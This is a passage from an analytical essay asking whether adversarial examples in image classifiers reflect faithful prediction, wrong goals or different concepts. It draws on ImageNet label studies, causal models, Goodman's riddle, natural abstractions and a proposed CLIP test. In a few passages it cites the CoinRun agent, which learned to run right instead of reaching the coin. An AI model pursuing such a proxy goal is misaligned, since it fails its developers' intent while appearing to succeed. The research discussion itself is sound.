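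Another possible target is the label that annotators would give to images from that distribution, which does not always match the dataset's label. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name, then asked annotators only whether each picture contained that class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked annotators to pick the main object instead (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020). In 650 of 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators picked something other than the dataset's label. For example, a picture labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, might mainly show a military uniform. Models still predicted the dataset's label for such pictures much more often than if they had chosen among the objects at random.

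The mismatch can also favour the models. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), annotators now prefer models' predictions to the original labels on average. Non-robust features are also legitimate evidence of what annotators would say about ordinary pictures, because they help predict it. But a target limited to those pictures does not determine how a model should classify attacked ones.

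People who call adversarial examples errors usually have a broader goal in mind for the classifier, which is to give any image the label a person would. By that standard, a non-robust feature is only a clue to the correct label. It works on ordinary photographs but misleads the classifier on attacked ones, such as an altered photograph of a dog that a person still recognizes as a dog.

Finally, the target could be what the pictured thing really is, such as whether the animal in front of the camera was a cat. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 experts check 13,450 wildlife pictures from ImageNet and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. Of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", only two showed that species, and almost all the others showed domestic ferrets. A classifier that identified the species correctly would score very badly on this class.

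If a classifier is meant to predict what something really is, a pattern people cannot see might be better evidence than anything they can see. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) mentions X-ray images whose labels come from a biopsy, so the labels do not depend on what anyone sees in the images. But altering a photograph of a dog does not change the animal, so "cat" is still the wrong label.

| Target | Non-robust feature, ordinary image | Answering "cat" for an altered dog |
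|---|---|---|
| Low loss on the training distribution | Correct to use | Usually not covered, but can be the best answer |
| Annotators' labels for images from that distribution | Correct to use | Not covered |
| A person's label for any image | Useful but fallible | Wrong |
| The real kind | Useful but fallible, perhaps better than human sight | Wrong |

### A human phenomenon?

Ilyas and colleagues judge classifiers by something close to the narrowest target, which is why they call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They argue that people decide which changes count as small, and that a classifier trained only for accuracy has no access to that decision.

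In a blog post about the paper, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a planet called Erm. Its blind inhabitants gain status by sorting tiny images into ten categories that mean nothing to them, and they have names for the most useful patterns. One day they find a paper by humans, who add some noise to a "2" and expect the result still to be a "2". This baffles the inhabitants, because the noise is a GAB, a well-known sign of a "4".

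In the lecture *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry, a member of the same team, replaces "dog" and "cat" with "tap" and "toc". Someone who knew nothing about animals could only look for patterns that separate taps from tocs, and faint patterns would work as well as ears. Mądry also reports a version of the shifted-label experiment that uses only CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. After training on attacked pictures with the labels swapped, a classifier got 78% of ordinary pictures right. In the slides, Mądry calls the human and machine methods "equally valid classification methods" and concludes that models have no reason to favour the human one. Mądry uses the milder phrase "largely a human phenomenon" in another set of slides, *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*.

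The point about similarity seems right, because researchers choose the permitted changes so that people's answers stay the same, and people are therefore almost guaranteed to pass the test. If a network's responses determined which images counted as similar, people would fail instead, as they did with the model metamers of Feather and colleagues.

But if the target is the actual kind of animal, the classifier's answer is wrong regardless of how humans see the picture, because the animal in front of the camera was a dog. The two methods are equally valid only for someone who cares only about accuracy on the given data, and most people who use a classifier want to know what the animal is.

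### Why an unseen pattern predicts the label

Annotators label a picture by what they see in it. A pattern they cannot see does not affect the label, and predicts it only because the animal in the picture produces both the pattern and the visible shape. If someone changes the pattern directly, the visible shape stays the same, so the pattern no longer predicts the label.

An invented example shows the difference. Half of a set of pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a faint pattern occurs in 90% of the cat pictures and 10% of the dog pictures. Then

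$$P(\text{cat}\mid\text{pattern}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{cat}\mid do(\text{pattern})) = 0.5$$

The first probability is for pictures in which the pattern occurs naturally. The $do$ in the second means someone has added the pattern to randomly chosen pictures, so it carries no information about the animal. Standard training learns the first relationship, and an attacker exploits the second. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes adversarial examples as interventions designed to expose a relationship that is not robust.

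Researchers have drawn different causal diagrams. For text classifiers, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) assumes that hidden factors such as writing style influence both the text and its label. Style therefore helps predict labels in ordinary data, but can be useless or harmful once an attacker controls it.

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) divides the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. It assumes that content and style are independent, but the two become linked once we know what the image looks like. If an animal looks orange in a photograph, its fur or the light could be responsible, so learning that the light was orange makes orange fur less likely. The paper argues that classifiers fit such links, and that adversarial examples are therefore "a model phenomenon rather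 than merely a human phenomenon".

This diagram does not quite fit the non-robust features described in 2019. In the diagram, style alone is uninformative about the label, whereas a useful non-robust feature correlates with the label by itself. The simpler account, in which the animal produces both the pattern and the visible shape, fits better. The reply to the human-phenomenon claim still has some merit, because reliance on the pattern is a fact about the network, even though people decide that the pattern should not matter.

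The simpler account needs two qualifications. First, each ImageNet picture and its proposed label came from a search query before any annotator saw the picture, so an unseen pattern could also be linked to a label through how people take photographs or how search engines select them. Second, if many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, as Springer and colleagues suggest, annotators see those parts but not the slight alteration that changes the classifier's answer.

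### Has the classifier learned how people label?

If annotators label pictures by looking at them, one might expect a well-trained classifier to learn to do what they do and to be as hard to fool. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) uses handwritten digits to explain why the origin of the labels could matter. A writer might draw digits from a list of labels, a writer might choose which digits to draw and record the labels too, or someone else might label finished images. All three processes can produce the same data. In the third, the image causes the label, and a classifier that came close to the real labelling process should be harder to attack.

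Researchers disagree about whether image classification infers causes from effects or effects from causes. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, regard it as inferring a cause from its effect, as when we infer from a drawing which digit the writer intended. They expect adversarial examples because such inferences can be unstable even when the process from cause to effect is simple. In the dialogue that ends *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one of two fictional students argues that in labelled photographs the pixels cause the label, through the annotator's judgement. The student argues that this relationship should stay stable when conditions change, because annotators turn pixels into labels in much the same way everywhere.

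Attacks change the classifier's answers but not the annotators' judgement, so training on human labels has not taught the classifier the process that produced them. Kilbertus and colleagues explain how this can happen with a borrowed distinction between imitating a process and identifying it. A model imitates a process if it gives the same outputs on inputs like those in training, which is what standard accuracy tests measure. It identifies the process only if it has learned the underlying rule.

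### What the labels leave open

The strict form of this argument assumes that a rule based on visible shape and a rule based on faint patterns agree on every image the training distribution can produce, but disagree on images altered by an attack. The training data then contain no evidence about which rule the developers wanted, however many labelled images they include, so a classifier that follows the faint patterns has not ignored anything in the data.

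A classifier with better intentions would still have this problem. A thought experiment from AI alignment research deliberately treats a classifier as a well-meaning person who takes the labelled pictures as examples of the intended category, not as its definition. If nearly all the training pictures of dumbbells also showed a flexed arm, this classifier could separate the two clues, notice when a new picture has the arm but no dumbbell, and report its doubts or ask for help. It could also detect that the altered picture of a panda contains an unusual pattern of tiny changes. But it could not work out whether the changes matter, because for all it knows, people can see them perfectly well and want the label "gibbon". It would need to know which pictures people regard as practically identical, and adversarial training supplies a crude version of that knowledge.

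A remedy that Kilbertus and colleagues propose has the same gap. Their ideal classifier would use a graphics program to render objects from every angle until it reproduced the picture, and then return the object's name. They show that nobody could fool this classifier if the program were perfect and the list of possible causes were finite. But an altered photograph of a dog might match no rendering exactly, and the classifier would then return no label even though a person would still see a dog. To accept near matches, it would need a rule for how close a match must be, which the labels don't provide.

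Data from several sources can sometimes show which features are unreliable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* tested this with handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digit's shape indicated the correct label 75% of the time. Colour did so 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. A network with standard training was 87.4% accurate on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The paper's method, which looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in both training sets, was 66.9% accurate on the test data. The small difference between the training sets was enough to show that colour was unreliable.

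This would work on non-robust features only if their usefulness varied between collections of ordinary photographs. The results on CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set, are discouraging because the classifier trained on shifted labels did about as well there as on the original test images. But CIFAR-10.1 was meant to resemble CIFAR-10, so photographs from a very different source might separate the features better.

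Strict underdetermination also requires the two rules to predict labels equally well, but in the worked example the fragile rule predicts them better.

### How much does the reading explain?

The faithful-prediction reading explains why accuracy on ordinary images is so high, and why it usually falls when training discourages non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained classifiers on medical images, using both ordinary test images and images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, changed contrast and compression.

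| Images | Standard, ordinary | Adversarial, ordinary | Standard, corrupted | Adversarial, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Discouraging classifiers from using non-robust features lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points across five datasets. On corrupted images, standard classifiers were 8 to 33 points less accurate than these classifiers on most datasets, but not on chest images for pneumonia. Training on corrupted images might have narrowed that gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not try it.

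These failures are harder to excuse than failures under attack, because no attacker is involved and a hospital that compresses its images or adjusts their contrast would reasonably expect the classifier to keep working. Nobody trained the classifier on such images, so one can still call it faithful to its training, but faithfulness in this sense gives users little assurance that the classifier will work.

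Non-robust features may also mislead classifiers on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures. The standard network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.00% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 4.28%. When the researchers removed the finest detail from the pictures that only the robust network had got right, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. The researchers conclude that non-robust features had pointed to the wrong class.

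This would not count against the faithful-prediction reading, because training lowers the average loss, and a feature that helps more often than it hurts is worth using. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because any two networks disagree about some borderline pictures. The standard network had also got every picture in this group wrong, so it could only improve. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group, but about as many new ones took their place, as one would expect of borderline cases.

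A more basic problem with this reading is that no label for an attacked image can be unfaithful if the target is low loss on a training distribution that never produces such images. The classifier could label the altered dog "cat", "truck" or "frog" and be equally faithful. The CoinRun agent would also count as faithful, because running to the right earned it full reward in training.

A stricter version avoids this by requiring the answer to follow from correlations in the training data. It implies that a classifier will answer "cat" for an image of a dog that carries a cat's non-robust features, which often happens. It also excludes the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe, because no correlation in the data supports the classifier's answer in those cases.

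### Wrong goal or faulty specification?

On the faithful-prediction reading, the fault lies in the specification rather than the classifier. The developers wanted the classifier to give any picture the label a person would, but their loss function only measured how well it predicted labels for pictures from one distribution.

The stricter version of this reading leads to the same predictions about a trained classifier as the wrong-goal reading. Someone who thinks the classifier's goal is to detect cat patterns would expect the same answer for each picture as someone who thinks it uses cat patterns to predict labels faithfully.

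We can see a difference only by comparing the classifier with others that training could have produced. If the problem is the specification, the intended rule has a higher loss than the fragile one, and better optimisation will keep producing fragile classifiers. If the intended rule has an equally low loss, the specification allows it, and something else, such as the network's design or the training procedure, must have led to the fragile one. This second case would be closer to what happened in CoinRun.

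The worked example is clearly a fault in the specification, but the case of photographs is less clear. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is still less accurate on ordinary images than the best standard ones, which suggests that non-robust features lower the loss. But robust training has improved a lot since 2018, so the limits of current methods may explain part of the difference. If someone built a classifier that resisted attacks and was as accurate as the best standard ones, the specification alone would no longer explain why standard training produces fragile classifiers.

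## Does it have the right target but different concepts?

A classifier that relies on non-robust features uses different cues from people, and its categories have different boundaries from theirs on images that aren't ordinary photographs. There is little evidence that it uses entirely different categories. For most classifiers, we can't tell from their answers whether their concepts or their goal is wrong. This is easier to test in models such as CLIP, which receive their target as text.

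### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version is that the classifier recognises the same category by different cues, as one birdwatcher may know a species by its song and another by its plumage. A stronger version is that its category has different boundaries, which match ours on ordinary images but include some images we would leave out and leave out some we would include. The strongest version is that the classifier has different categories, so it sorts even ordinary images into groups that cut across ours.

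There is strong evidence that classifiers use different cues from people. In the shifted-label experiment, they learned to recognise ordinary photographs from patterns people don't notice. But using a different cue doesn't necessarily mean having a different concept. A birdwatcher who mistakes a recording for a nightingale will change her mind when she sees the loudspeaker, because she treats the song only as evidence of the bird. A standard classifier still outputs "cat" when a faint pattern is added to a photograph of a dog, even though the dog's whole shape is visible, so it is unclear whether the pattern is its evidence for a cat or part of its concept of a cat.

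Attacked photographs, and the noise-like images that networks label with confidence, are also good evidence for different boundaries. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that a learned category of birds may be a "squiggly alien set in imagespace". One of its examples needs no human judgement, because geometry fixes the right answer. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in a high-dimensional space and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the axes were too short or too long to keep the boundary between the two spheres. The network must therefore misclassify some points on the spheres, although they are too rare for random testing to find.

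That network's boundary was inaccurate where almost no training points fell, even though the network had not picked up an unfamiliar cue. So a category can have the wrong boundaries without any non-robust feature.

Evidence for different categories is much weaker. Standard classifiers learn from human labels, and high accuracy means that they group ordinary photographs much as we do. Networks trained without labels are a better test. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a linear classifier predicted CIFAR-10 classes from such a network's representations with 78.5% accuracy. This suggests that the network had learned something close to our categories without labels. However, the linear classifier needed labels to find those categories, and other groupings might have been just as easy to extract.

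*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, by the philosopher Boge (2024), offers a term that fits the version about boundaries. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks, but not in every task outside it. Boge argues that a real concept is stable, open to revision and connected to other concepts. Someone with the concept of a dog can use its links to legs, fur and ears in a new situation, while a network trained to minimise one loss may lack those links. Boge treats adversarial examples as a direct way to expose a mere proxy. But a proxy isn't always inferior to a concept, because a network may succeed at tasks where no human concept helps.

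### Goodman's riddle

Labelled images can fail to settle what belongs in a category. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) gives the example of pictures labelled "kitchen". The same pictures could illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", and only a collection that varied in all these respects could rule out the alternatives.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects non-robust features with an older version of this problem, Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours after $t$.

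We define "grue" by mentioning a time, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to do the same to define "green", as "grue before $t$, but bleen afterwards". So the mention of a time doesn't give us a reason to reject "grue" over "green". Goodman concluded that we project "green" rather than "grue" into the future only because "green" is established in our practice.

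W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped which similarities we notice. Keeping track of green things helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us. Buckner points out that this doesn't make other features unreliable. Quine himself expected scientists in mature fields to give up our inborn sense of similarity wherever other categories predicted better. So a pattern that people cannot see isn't necessarily spurious.

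The comparison with "grue" is imperfect. No emerald examined before $t$ can support "green" over "grue", but robust and non-robust features predict different labels for some ordinary images, and in the worked example the non-robust feature fits the data better.

### Real patterns that people cannot perceive

If predictive success is what matters, some of these patterns may be real features of the world that human senses miss. Buckner gives the example of animals with four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three. Such an animal can see a real colour contrast in plumage that looks dull to us.

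Protein folding is a more speculative example. The first time DeepMind's AlphaFold entered a protein-folding competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner suggests that networks may succeed at this task by detecting patterns spread across a whole protein. Like non-robust features, these patterns would be useful but too complex for people to grasp.

This supports the existence of useful patterns that people cannot understand, but such patterns need not be fragile and may be very hard to disturb. Buckner uses "non-robust" to mean roughly "inscrutable to humans", whereas the 2019 definition concerns only fragility. A feature that is fragile under that definition may still be part of something visible.

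Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, argues that networks' answers to adversarial examples may correctly report what a picture resembles. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find it hard to distinguish something that resembles an object from something that looks like a real one, so we should not hold a network to a standard we only imagine people meet.

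Buckner relies here on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can guess a network's labels, but a reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues weakened that finding. Resemblance also explains little about an altered photograph of a dog that looks nothing like a cat to most people.

### Patterns as artefacts

Buckner thinks the debate has overlooked the possibility that some non-robust features are artefacts, which fall between real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. They can mislead or inform us, depending on whether we know where they come from. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself has changed, while one who does can work out the train's speed.

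Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. Take a signal that switches back and forth between −1 and 1, with an upward jump at $x = 0$. The sum of its first $N$ waves is

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, the sum should equal 1. With five waves, it peaks at about 1.18, 18 degrees past the jump in a 360-degree cycle. With 125 waves, it still peaks at about 1.18, but only 0.72 degrees past the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it.

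The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner notes that it could help someone measure the rhythm of a heartbeat, but that using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake. If non-robust features are like this, a classifier may be right to use them on ordinary photographs but wrong to treat them as accurate elsewhere.

Neural networks are already known to produce some artefacts, such as the faint checkerboard patterns in pictures from early image generators. Researchers traced these patterns to the step size the networks used when enlarging an image, and reduced them by using a different enlarging method. Buckner wants a similar theory for classifiers that would sort non-robust features into types and identify the conditions that produce each type. Goh's contaminated features, which mix a robust useful signal with a fragile useless one,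 are an early candidate for one of these types. Buckner compares them to "grue" and regards them as unwanted artefacts, because a cleaner feature could always replace them.

Buckner would consider keeping Goh's other type of feature, the sum of many weak signals, for scientific use. But Buckner describes the sum as robust, while Goh presented it as an example of a non-robust feature. Scientists who kept sums like feature B would also keep the vulnerability.

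Buckner proposes telling artefacts from real patterns by triangulation, which means training many different kinds of network on the same data and placing more trust in the features that keep appearing. Attacks transfer between networks of different designs, so the features behind them are not artefacts of one design. But Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. The features could therefore be artefacts of a training method, or real patterns that are useful for only some tasks, and triangulation alone cannot show which.

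The 2019 experiments also showed that the useful patterns are present in photographs before any network processes them, which limits what an artefact could be here. The patterns might still come from the camera or image compression instead of the animal. The networks' design could also determine which of many real patterns a classifier picks up, so there could still be artefacts in Buckner's sense, which come from the interaction of data and network.

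### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Some AI safety researchers see adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. People cannot observe or write down the process they use to label images, so developers try to teach it to a network through examples. The trained network agrees with people on nearly all new photographs, even noisy ones, but attacks show that it has learned a different function. In a space with thousands of dimensions, disagreements can be too rare for random testing to find, yet numerous enough that a deliberate search finds one close to almost any picture. Human values are also hard to write down, so a system might match them on average and still fail badly when something searches for its weak points.

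The comparison shows how much ordinary test accuracy can miss. It doesn't show whether the network has a wrong concept or a wrong goal, because either could produce the disagreement. The argument also assumes that no small change could make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, but experiments with robust networks suggest that people can be misled too. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, changes with a combined size of up to 30 moved people's judgements from one category to another, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. Two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. But 30 is ten times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used for Restricted ImageNet, and people saw the pictures for at most 0.8 seconds.

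The essay presents these results as a hopeful sign that training can bring a network's boundaries closer to ours. It also describes attacks on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. The attacker had to make changes a person would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more general reason to expect agreement. John Wentworth divides it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that a short summary of most physical systems contains everything that matters far away from them. For example, a gear consists of countless atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the machine. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that many different kinds of learner will arrive at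 them.

Separately trained networks share non-robust features that people don't use. The overlap is narrow, since the networks had similar designs and learned from similar photographs, but it means that features shared between networks aren't necessarily human concepts.

Evidence for wider agreement among learners is mixed, according to the review *Natural Abstractions*. Image networks often develop similar internal features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But some features appear in only one network, and separately trained copies of the language model BERT behave differently on new tasks. When the review appeared in 2023, no theorem showed that different learners must converge. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners with different senses can form different abstractions of the same world. This may well apply to a classifier that receives only still images and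 never sees an animal move.

The hypothesis could also be true without making classifiers harder to fool. *Natural Abstractions* describes one mathematical version in which natural abstractions depend on redundant information, which we can recover from many parts of a system. Feature B meets this condition, because any 50 of its 100 pixels give the correct label about 98% of the time. Redundancy protects it against random damage, but not against an attacker who shifts every pixel in the same direction.

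Another version defines the abstraction as the smallest hidden variable that, once known, makes the parts of a system independent of one another. In the worked example, this variable is the label. Once we know the label, feature A and the pixels give no further information about each other. By this definition, a person who relies on A and a classifier that relies on B have the same abstraction but infer it from different evidence. Even this mildest version of the concept-mismatch reading is enough to explain the attack.

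### Wrong concept or wrong goal?

The difficulty of separating skills from goals in a classifier with fixed outputs applies to its concepts too. Suppose we describe the classifier as two steps,

$$C(x) = G(K(x))$$

where $K$ sorts the image into a category and $G$ turns the category into an answer. For an altered photograph of a dog, the concept-mismatch reading is that $K$ puts the picture among the cats and $G$ correctly reports the result. The wrong-goal reading is that $K$ registers a dog's shape together with a cat's faint pattern, and $G$ reports the pattern. Both descriptions give the answer "cat", and we can make them agree on every other image too. No test of the classifier's answers can then favour one over the other.

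Looking inside the network helps only a little. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* reports on simple detectors trained to identify concepts such as colour from each layer of CLIP-based models. Attacks changed the detectors' outputs only in the later layers. In other classifiers, a picture of a dog altered to be classified as a car kept mostly dog-like features in the intermediate layers. A detector shows only that the information can be extracted, so these results don't establish that the network has the right concept and fails to act on it. Whether the network "has" the concept still depends on which layer we choose as the end of $K$.

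### A model that receives its target as text

CLIP takes the target as a separate input, so we don't have to choose the dividing line ourselves. The argument that follows is an inference from how CLIP works and doesn't appear in any of the works discussed above.

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, scaled to length one. The score for an image $x$ and a description $t$ is

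$$s(x, t) = f(x) \cdot g(t)$$

A user writes the descriptions and can change them at any time, while the image encoder stays the same. If an attack changes the encoder's output $f(x)$ by $\Delta$, the score for any description $t$ changes by $\Delta \cdot g(t)$, including descriptions written after the attack.

Suppose the CoinRun agent could follow instructions. If it runs to the end of the level whether we tell it to reach the coin or avoid it, its goal is wrong, because the instruction makes no difference. If it instead goes to a gem when we tell it to reach the coin, and keeps away from the gem when we tell it to avoid the coin, it has the goal we gave it but the wrong concept of a coin.

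We can ask the same about CLIP. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog to match "a photo of a cat". If CLIP then selects the picture when we search for cats, leaves it out when we search for dogs, and also matches it with "an animal that purrs", the error comes from the image encoder, whatever target we name. The fault is then in how the model sorts images, the closest thing it has to a concept.

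Some existing results fit this pattern. CLIP closely matched noise-like images with descriptions, even meaningless ones. LLaVA, which uses CLIP, gave a wrong answer about the attacked weevil and missed its snout. Adversarial training of the image component raised LLaVA's average score across several kinds of task. But these experiments had other purposes. A direct test would compare one altered picture with many descriptions that the attacker had not used.

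In such a test, errors on both "dog" and "puppy" would hardly be two separate pieces of evidence, because the text encoder gives the two words similar lists of numbers. Comparing the altered picture with real photographs, without using text, would be more informative. If $f$ places the picture among real cats, the encoder is treating it as a cat. But $f$ might place it elsewhere, because an optimised image can score much higher with a description than a real photograph does. An attack could therefore exploit the way CLIP compares images with text without making $f$ place the picture near any real cat. If rewording the descriptions alone restored the right answers, the way the user had stated the target would be partly at fault. The method that defends CLIP by adjusting its prompts might be an example, if its results hold up.

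An error that persists when the encoder stays the same and the target changes could still be an adversarial bug. It could come from a quirk of one set of parameters, which is hardly a concept. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the 2019 retraining test with a new encoder.

A defender of the wrong-goal reading can also reply that a description is only an input, and that CLIP's real goal came from its training, which rewarded it for matching pictures with their captions. On this view, the encoder embodies that goal, so errors that follow the encoder are errors of the goal. The test separates the target a user states from the rest of the model, so it can rule out that CLIP is ignoring the stated target. It cannot rule out a wrong goal in this broader sense, or that the encoder faithfully uses whatever helps predict captions. The test can't be run at all on a classifier with fixed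 labels, such as the ResNet-50 in the 2019 experiments.
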